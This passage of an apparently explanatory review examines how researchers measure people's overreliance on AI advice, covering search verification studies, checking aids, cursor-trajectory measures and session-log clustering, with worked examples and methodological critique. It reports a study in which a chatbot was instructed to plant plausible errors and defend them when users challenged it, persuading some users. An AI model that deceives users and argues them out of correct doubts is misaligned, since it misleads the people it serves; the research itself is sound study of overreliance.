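| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 36% | 55% | 95% |
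| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 59% | 64% | 36% |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 73% | 59% | 14% |

The right answers, taken from systematic reviews of the medical evidence, were "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others. Searching made people much more accurate on the first two and much less accurate on the others, but their confidence rose on all four. On traction, average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 out of seven while the share of right answers fell from 59 to 14 per cent. Much of what people found probably presented these treatments as helpful. Someone who verified the answer by comparing two such pages and finding that they agreed would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

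Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was usually the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, when it wrongly named Venezuela as the South American country with the second-highest plant biodiversity, participants could find the same ranking on Wikipedia. It's therefore not surprising that the number of ordinary websites participants visited was unrelated to their accuracy.

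Visits to other AI tools did predict accuracy, and the paper suggests that consulting a second AI may be a good way to check the first. But the researchers also separated differences between people from differences within the same person. People who generally used more AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they used more tools than usual. That looks more like a difference in skill or effort than a benefit of consulting another AI.

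Difficulty can also hide a benefit of checking. Participants in the health study used both the search engine and the chatbot more often for the two questions they mostly got wrong, and they verified more in sessions where they used both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking doubles the share of right answers on hard questions and makes no difference on easy ones:

| | Checked | Didn't check |
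| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 10 of 10 right | 30 of 30 right |
| Hard questions | 12 of 30 right | 2 of 10 right |
| All questions | 22 of 40 right (55%) | 32 of 40 right (80%) |

People check mostly on the hard questions, which makes checking look harmful when all the questions are pooled. A correlation near zero across easy and hard questions is therefore compatible with a real benefit. Mayerhofer and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why people who used both tools were right in only 47 per cent of sessions, compared with 77 per cent for those who used only the search engine and 76 per cent for those who used only the chatbot. Comparing sessions on the same question would help, but each question had only 22 sessions, and the question about sealants can't show a difference because everyone answered it correctly.

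The studies also counted different things as verification. Mayerhofer and colleagues included judging a source by its origin, deciding which of several sources was better, looking for agreement between sources and comparing an answer with what the person already knew. Judging a source by its origin was the most common, in 43 of the 88 sessions. It may help people avoid a bad website, but they can't learn whether traction works by recognising a medical publisher's name. Comparing an answer with existing knowledge requires no new information, and most participants knew little about these topics. Counting only cases in which people found evidence about the treatment might have produced a stronger correlation, or a negative one if most of that evidence was misleading.

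Unlike click logs, think-aloud recordings can capture a check that someone makes in their head or on a page that is already open. But they depend on the judgment of whoever codes them. The coders in this study reached only moderate agreement (a score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect) before one researcher coded all the transcripts.

What people see after they click also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from science articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong. Everyone had to click a button to open a checking aid, and the researchers randomly assigned them to see the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an explanation by another AI.

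| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are estimated from the rates of correct judgments and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as people with the full article. They made up for it by accepting nearly all the right answers, which were the majority. If half of the answers had been wrong, their accuracy at the same rates would have been about 69 per cent, compared with 82 or 83 per cent for the other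 two groups.

A click log would have shown little difference between the three groups, because they all pressed the same button to open an aid. The explanation, written by a second AI, was quick to read and often supported the first AI's answer, partly because the researchers had asked the second AI to justify it. Sometimes the second AI explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. An AI that weighed the evidence on both sides might have been more helpful. The explanation was a disadvantage only for complicated answers, such as lists and summaries. For short facts, such as the location of a study, the type of aid had no significant effect on accuracy.

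Irons and colleagues removed articles for which participants hadn't opened the aid often enough. In the groups with paragraphs or explanations, participants had to open it for at least four of an article's five answers. Participants who lost two or more of their three articles, either in this way or by finishing too quickly, were replaced. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how well each aid works for people who open it, but not of how many people would open it. These rules would have excluded people like the 189 who never clicked on Theta's sources.

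## Cursor paths and action sequences as signs of reliance

Many people use AI advice without opening a source or a reference page, so a log of what they open would be empty. But any computer task involves movements that can be recorded. Some researchers have looked for signs of reliance in the path a cursor takes to an answer button, and others in the order in which people scroll, copy, type and pause over a whole session. If either method worked, researchers could study reliance in ordinary software without hiding information in closed cells, and a program might detect that someone was accepting a wrong answer before they submitted it.

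### The two-button task

In the usual mouse-tracking task, people move the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two buttons in the upper corners. The task works only if they start to move before they have finished deciding. According to *Review of mouse-tracker technology in psychological research* (Sidorchuk and Korovkin, 2025), researchers assume that the cursor drifts at each moment towards whichever answer is more active in the person's mind. In one experiment described in the review, people sorted animals into categories, and their paths to "mammal" bent further towards "fish" for a whale than for a cat.

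Four measures describe the path:

- Path length is the total distance the cursor travels.
- Maximum deviation is the greatest distance between the path and a straight line from the start to the chosen button, measured at right angles to the line.
- Area is the size of the region between the path and the straight line.
- Direction reversals are the number of times the cursor switches between moving left and moving right.

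Suppose Daniel has to accept or reject an AI's recommendation. His cursor starts at (0, 0), the "accept" button is at (6, 8) and the "reject" button is at (−6, 8), with distances in centimetres. He moves straight up to (0, 8), then right to "accept". His path is 8 + 6 = 14 cm long, and the direct route is √(6² + 8²) = 10 cm. The path and the direct route form a triangle with an area of ½ × 6 × 8 = 24 cm². The maximum deviation is the height of this triangle measured from its 10 cm side, which is 2 × 24 ÷ 10 = 4.8 cm.

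Elif also accepts, but she first heads straight for "reject", turns round halfway there, at (−3, 4), and then goes straight to "accept".

| Measure | Direct path | Daniel | Elif |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path length | 10 cm | 14 cm | 14.8 cm |
| Maximum deviation | 0 cm | 4.8 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Area | 0 cm² | 24 cm² | 24 cm² |
| Direction reversals | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Daniel and Elif have the same maximum deviation and area, although Daniel's cursor was never closer to "reject" than to "accept" and Elif's went halfway to "reject". Their movements would look equivalent in a paper that reported only those two measures.

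### What can bend a path

Daniel's path may have bent because he was tempted to reject the advice, or because he read it late. Sidorchuk and Korovkin describe studies in which the critical information stays hidden until the participant moves the cursor upwards. Everyone in such a study has to start by moving up, so Daniel may have read the recommendation on the way and turned right as soon as he understood it. Or he may always move up and then across, whatever he is deciding.

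Researchers can test for habit by swapping the two buttons between trials and by adding trials in which a button lights up and the participant only has to click it. If Daniel's path also bends by 4 cm on those trials, most of the 4.8 cm is unrelated to the advice. To test for late reading, they can vary when the recommendation appears. If he turns half a second later whenever the advice appears half a second later, he probably turns when he takes it in.

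Attraction to the other answer is harder to isolate, because the buttons and timing have to stay the same while the evidence for the answer not chosen changes. On the loan board from the earlier examples, a study could show all participants applicant A's payment history before they move the cursor, and include a default in half of the trials. If people who accept the AI's recommendation of A take a more curved path after seeing a default, the default probably drew them towards "reject".

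Researchers usually count a bend in the cursor path towards the button the participant did not choose as positive and a bend away from it as negative. Without the sign, a wide swing away from "reject" on the way to "accept" would look like attraction to "reject".

Even with these controls, the result may depend on how researchers set up the task. Sidorchuk and Korovkin point out that there are no agreed standards. Some researchers tell participants to start moving at once and others don't, some require a click on the button and others end the trial when the cursor reaches it, and cursor speeds differ. A common recommendation is to slow the cursor and switch off acceleration, but it rests mostly on theory. *Lost to translation* (Grage, Schoemann and colleagues, 2019) examines how such design choices affect what researchers can infer about thinking from movement.

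The rule for when the movement must start is probably the most important design choice. If Daniel is free to wait, he may make up his mind and then move in a straight line, however hard the decision was. *Exploring the impact of stimulus–stimulus and stimulus–response conflicts on computer mouse trajectories* describes a hypothetical result in which conflict delays the movement but doesn't change its shape, because the competition between the answers would have ended before the hand moved. A straight path is therefore weak evidence of an easy decision unless the paper also reports how long people waited before moving.

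### Averages that hide changes of mind

Most papers show an average path for each condition, which can look different from the individual movements it averages. If Elif makes ten movements, eight of them straight and two like the one in the table, her average maximum deviation is 0.96 cm. Someone whose ten paths all bend gently by 0.96 cm has the same average but never changes direction.

Tonn, Schaaf and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies*, show that this has misled researchers, including themselves. They re-analysed 12 published experiments on whether people's movements bend towards where they expect the movement to produce a visual effect. In one experiment, maximum deviation averaged 15.6 pixels when the effect would appear on the opposite side of the screen from the target, and 0.8 pixels when it would appear on the same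 side. The researchers had taken such differences as evidence that expecting the effect steers the hand throughout the movement.

Tonn and colleagues then removed every trial in which the cursor had first moved past the edge of the start area on the wrong side. This excluded 17.5 per cent of the trials with opposite-side effects and 9.8 per cent of the others, and the difference in deviation disappeared. The difference had come from a minority of trials in which people set off towards the wrong target and corrected themselves. Cursor speed also supported separating these trials from the rest, because the cursor slowed down and then sped up again around the point of greatest deviation in the corrected movements, whereas the other movements were smooth.

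In a study of advice, the corrected movements may be the most interesting. When Elif moves the cursor toward "reject" and then turns back, she may be giving up a correct doubt about the AI. Tonn and colleagues acknowledge that some fields want to study movements that begin before the decision is complete. Researchers can keep the trials with reversals but report them separately, giving their share of all trials and the average bend of the cursor path in the rest.

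### Trust, confidence and cursor movement

In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) tested whether cursor paths could be an easy way to measure trust in AI. They analysed data from 146 people in the United Kingdom who judged whether tweets were too offensive to publish. A simulated AI gave a recommendation on each tweet. Each person judged the same 20 tweets twice, once with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time and once with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time. The screen displayed the AI's accuracy. The researchers chose tweets that earlier raters had not clearly identified as offensive.

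Participants read the tweet, then pressed a start button near the bottom of the screen. The AI's recommendation appeared in green for "publish" or red for "do not publish". Two answer buttons in the same colours appeared with it, in the upper corners. The buttons changed sides in half of the trials. After each answer, but before learning whether it was right, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision.

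The table shows standardised regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.12 means that movements were 0.12 standard deviations faster when ratings were one standard deviation higher. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients. The last column gives the share of the variance that each model explained, including the contributions of age, gender and the AI's accuracy.

| Measure | Trust in the AI | Confidence in own decision | Variance explained |
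| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to answer | −0.07* | −0.13* | 3% |
| Time before first movement | −0.02 | −0.12* | 1.6% |
| Average speed | 0.12* | 0.17* | 8% |
| Maximum speed | 0.05* | 0.00 | 0.8% |
| Path length | −0.05* | −0.05* | 0.9% |
| Maximum deviation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1% or less |
| Area | 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |

People who trusted the AI more took shorter paths and moved faster, but so did people who were more confident in their own decision. A quick, direct movement could come from someone who relies on the AI or from someone who ignores it because they are sure of the answer. Time and average speed were more strongly linked to confidence than to trust. Age had a coefficient of −0.18 for average speed, larger in magnitude than the coefficients for trust and confidence, so a program that used speed to measure trust might mainly pick out young people. Dechant and colleagues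 recommend combining mouse data with ratings and other measures.

The two measures of how far the path bends, maximum deviation and area, had no detectable link with trust or confidence. This may be partly because participants did not have to move at once, so they could read the recommendation and decide before moving straight to a button. The link between low confidence and a later start fits this explanation. The researchers also ignored the sign when calculating the area, which mixes bends towards the rejected button with bends away from it.

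Their models also leave out whether the participant followed the advice. If participants are drawn to the AI's answer, their cursor paths should be straighter when they accept it and more curved when they reject it, so pooling the two could hide a real effect. The experiment reveals little about overreliance, because the analysis relates movement to ratings and not to whether participants accepted wrong recommendations.

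Even the significant results are less certain than they look. The regressions seem to treat the 5,840 trials as independent, although each person contributed 40. The researchers also didn't know the type or sensitivity of each participant's mouse. Someone with a fast mouse who tends to give high ratings would add 40 trials that link trust with speed. Comparing each person's high-trust trials with their own low-trust trials would remove such differences. The coefficient for path length is so small that it might not remain significant in that comparison. The result for maximum speed is unclear because the paper reports it as significant in one place and not in another.

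No newer published experiment seems to have recorded cursor trajectories while people responded to AI advice, but related work has continued. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* uses response times instead of cursor paths. In its first experiment, participants agreed with an algorithm about as often as with a person, but were slower to accept the algorithm's advice. A model fitted to both choices and response times suggests that they wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting algorithmic advice. The extra time could reflect more careful checking or discomfort with the source.

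The other line of research combines cursor paths with eye tracking. *Your computer mouse and your eye movements help predict your choices*, a newsletter from the journal OBHDP, summarises two experiments by Geoffrey Fisher in which both measures predicted people's choices. According to the newsletter, eye movements usually reflect what people are looking at, and cursor paths may reflect what they are considering. The experiments didn't involve AI advice, but the same combination could show whether someone had read the recommendation before their cursor path bent.

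### From single answers to whole sessions

A cursor trajectory covers the last second or two of a decision. Work with a chatbot can last an hour and may not involve an "accept" button, so researchers need a record of the whole session. Liu and colleagues, whose split-screen study of 77 chatbot users was described earlier, trace this approach to 2011 research on paid online workers, in which Rzeszotarski and Kittur used clicks, scrolling and key presses to predict the quality of the work. In 2022, Mozannar and others used telemetry, meaning automatic records of how programmers use an AI tool's code suggestions, to study how programmers spend their time when working with them. They proposed wasted effort and long delays as possible signs of overreliance.

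Liu and colleagues gave participants three kinds of task, each with a 15-minute limit. They instructed a chatbot based on GPT-4 to make plausible errors and defend them if challenged.

| Task | Planted misinformation | Overreliance score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with convincing reasons | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
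| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 errors, such as false prices and locations | Share of the 20 errors left in the plan |

In the ranking task, each person ranked one set of items with the chatbot and another without it. The researchers rescaled the difference between the two conditions so that the lowest participant scored 0 and the highest scored 1. A score of 0.5 therefore shows where a person falls relative to the other participants, not that they accepted half of the errors.

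### How the researchers grouped the actions

The raw logs contained thousands of tiny events, so the researchers first merged them into larger actions. For example, they combined a series of small cursor movements into one movement with a total distance and duration. After removing incomplete records, they had usable logs from 62 people for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip.

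They then cut each log into windows of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. A full 15-minute task produces 891 ten-second windows, each sharing nine seconds with the next. They gave every window the person's overreliance score for the whole task.

Next, the researchers turned each action into a list of 37 numbers recording its type, time, page and details such as the length of the pasted text. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress data and then rebuild the original from it, reduced each window to 64 numbers. Windows with similar sequences of actions should have similar numbers. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of task and window length, 18 in all.

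A clustering program then grouped windows with similar numbers. Because the results depend on how similar windows must be to be grouped, the researchers ran the program with many settings and kept clusters that appeared in at least three of them. This produced 154 clusters. They kept a cluster only if its average overreliance score in held-out test data was within 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of its average in the rest of the data, and the two sets of scores did not differ significantly.

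Of the 54 clusters that passed, 18 had significantly higher or lower overreliance than the other windows for the same task and window length. The researchers read typical sequences from these clusters, compared them with what participants had written about their strategies, and described five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | With higher overreliance | With lower overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
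| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes followed by editing |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolling through the task page near the start, with pauses |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Three or four switches between pages in ten seconds, with a look at the chatbot for each item | One read through the answer, then a run of rankings without it |
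| Moving and editing | Summary | Fast scrolling and pointing at the same time, then a long copy or paste | Stopping at particular words to click, type and delete |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting in the chatbot | Not found |

Pausing and then questioning the chatbot was associated with more overreliance, even though participants who did this seem to have noticed that something was wrong. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another explained the disagreement to the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me". They overrelied because they took their doubts back to the chatbot that had made the error. This is surprising because trajectory research usually treats hesitation as a sign of doubt, and one would expect doubters to rely on the AI less.

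This result depends heavily on the chatbot's instructions to defend its errors. If the chatbot had corrected itself when challenged, the same pause and question might have been associated with lower overreliance. A program trained to treat this pattern as a sign of overreliance would then interrupt people who were about to discover the mistake.

### How strong the evidence is

Liu and colleagues report which patterns went with high or low scores, but the text gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how many more errors frequent copiers kept than other people. The number of participants who showed each pattern is a poor substitute for effect sizes. It ranges from nine, for pausing before a prompt, to at most 36, and the paper's table and text sometimes differ, as with copying and pasting, where one gives 32 people and the other 36.

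The two filters are less demanding than they sound. A non-significant difference between two groups of scores doesn't show that they are similar, particularly when the test set includes few people. The limit of 0.15 is stricter, but its usefulness depends on how the researchers divided the data. All of a person's windows carry the same score, so if only some of Yusuf's windows were in the test set, their scores would match the rest perfectly even if his behaviour revealed nothing about other people. The paper describes checking the autoencoders on unseen participants, but it doesn't specify whether the cluster tests also kept each person's windows together.

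The number of comparisons is another concern. If none of the 54 clusters had any real link with overreliance, about three would still pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. Eighteen is many more than that, but the estimate of three assumes that each participant counts as one observation. If the test counted overlapping windows instead, a few participants who scrolled for a long time could supply hundreds of nearly identical observations, and far more than three clusters might look significant by chance.

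The participants' own accounts give the patterns some independent support. People with low scores on the summary said they changed the chatbot's sentences to fit their own understanding, and several with high scores said they looked over its summary quickly and then used it unchanged. But participants wrote only two sentences each, after the task. In pilot tests, the researchers asked people to think aloud, but unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found it an extra burden.

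Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation and unfamiliarity with the subject could all look like overreliance in the logs. The instructions also told participants to use the chatbot, and the researchers set the difficulty so that people would need its help to finish in 15 minutes. Participants may have copied paragraphs to finish on time.

### Whether copying is a sign of overreliance or part of the score

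For the trip and summary tasks, the overreliance score counts planted errors in the final text. Someone who pastes in a paragraph with three planted errors will have all three counted unless they edit them out, so the link between pasting and the score is partly built into the measurement.

The score also depends on how much of the chatbot's text a person uses. Suppose Yusuf pastes several passages about Copenhagen that contain eight planted errors, then looks up the details and corrects four, leaving four. Hana asks the chatbot one question, receives two planted errors and types both into her plan without checking them.

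| | Yusuf | Hana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors they received | 8 | 2 |
| Errors left in the plan | 4 | 2 |
| Overreliance score (out of 20 errors) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of received errors they accepted | 50% | 100% |

Yusuf's score is twice as high as Hana's, although he checked the chatbot's claims and she didn't. Dividing each score by the number of errors that person received would correctly put Yusuf below Hana. It would also make copying a fairer predictor, because people would no longer get higher scores just for using more of the chatbot's text.

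A stronger test would measure copying in one task and overreliance in another where pasting is impossible. The ranking task comes close, because participants entered their answers by clicking. The pattern in that task was to return to the chatbot for each item, which looks like copying its ranking by hand. So the behaviour isn't limited to pasted text, but it has much the same problem as a predictor of overreliance, since a person gets a high overreliance score by entering the chatbot's wrong ranking item by item.

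Researchers who study programming interpret the same kind of signal more favourably. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of GitHub users by Ziegler and others, which found that the share of AI suggestions a programmer accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than other measures were. Accepting many suggestions may be efficient when most of them are right.

### Using the patterns to trigger help

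Liu and colleagues hope that a program could detect these patterns and offer help at the right moment. When someone pastes a lot of text, the program might highlight the names and numbers and look for evidence about them. When someone scrolls and pastes in a hurry, it might divide the text into short pieces to check one at a time, or limit how fast they can scroll. The researchers haven't tested these ideas, and they say their data are insufficient for a predictive model.

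One obstacle is that the scores describe a whole task, whereas an alert has to appear at a particular moment. A window in which Yusuf copies a correct opening time has the same score as one in which he copies a false price. A model trained on these scores might identify people who tend to keep errors, but not the moment an error enters the document. To train a model to detect that moment, researchers would need to record when each planted error was pasted or typed and whether the person later corrected it.

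There is also little evidence on whether these patterns hold for new users, and none on whether they hold for new tasks. The researchers built a separate model for each task, and only one pattern, reading the task first, appeared in more than one model. To test both, they could train a model on the ranking and summary tasks and apply it to trip planning by people whose data were not used in training. They would also need sessions in which the chatbot was mostly right, because every participant in this study used one instructed to mislead them.

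A mostly accurate chatbot would produce many more false alarms. Suppose that a detector flags 70 per cent of the pasted passages that contain an unnoticed error and 20 per cent of those that don't. With invented figures for 1,000 passages:

| | Half of the passages contain an error | One in 20 contains an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts for passages with an error | 350 of 500 | 35 of 50 |
| Alerts for passages without an error | 100 of 500 | 190 of 950 |
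| Share of alerts that are correct | 78% | 16% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second, about five in six alerts are false. People would probably soon learn to dismiss them. A discreet highlight on a pasted number might still be worthwhile because it is easy to ignore, but slowing down someone's scrolling would be hard to justify with so many false alerts.

Before anyone builds such a system, it would be worth testing whether its alerts need to depend on behaviour. An experiment could randomly assign people to get alerts when a behavioural pattern appears, the same number of alerts at random moments, or no alerts. If both kinds of alert helped people catch the same number of errors, the benefit would come from the reminder, and there would be no need to monitor every click. A simpler system might check all pasted names and numbers against other sources, regardless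 of the user's behaviour.
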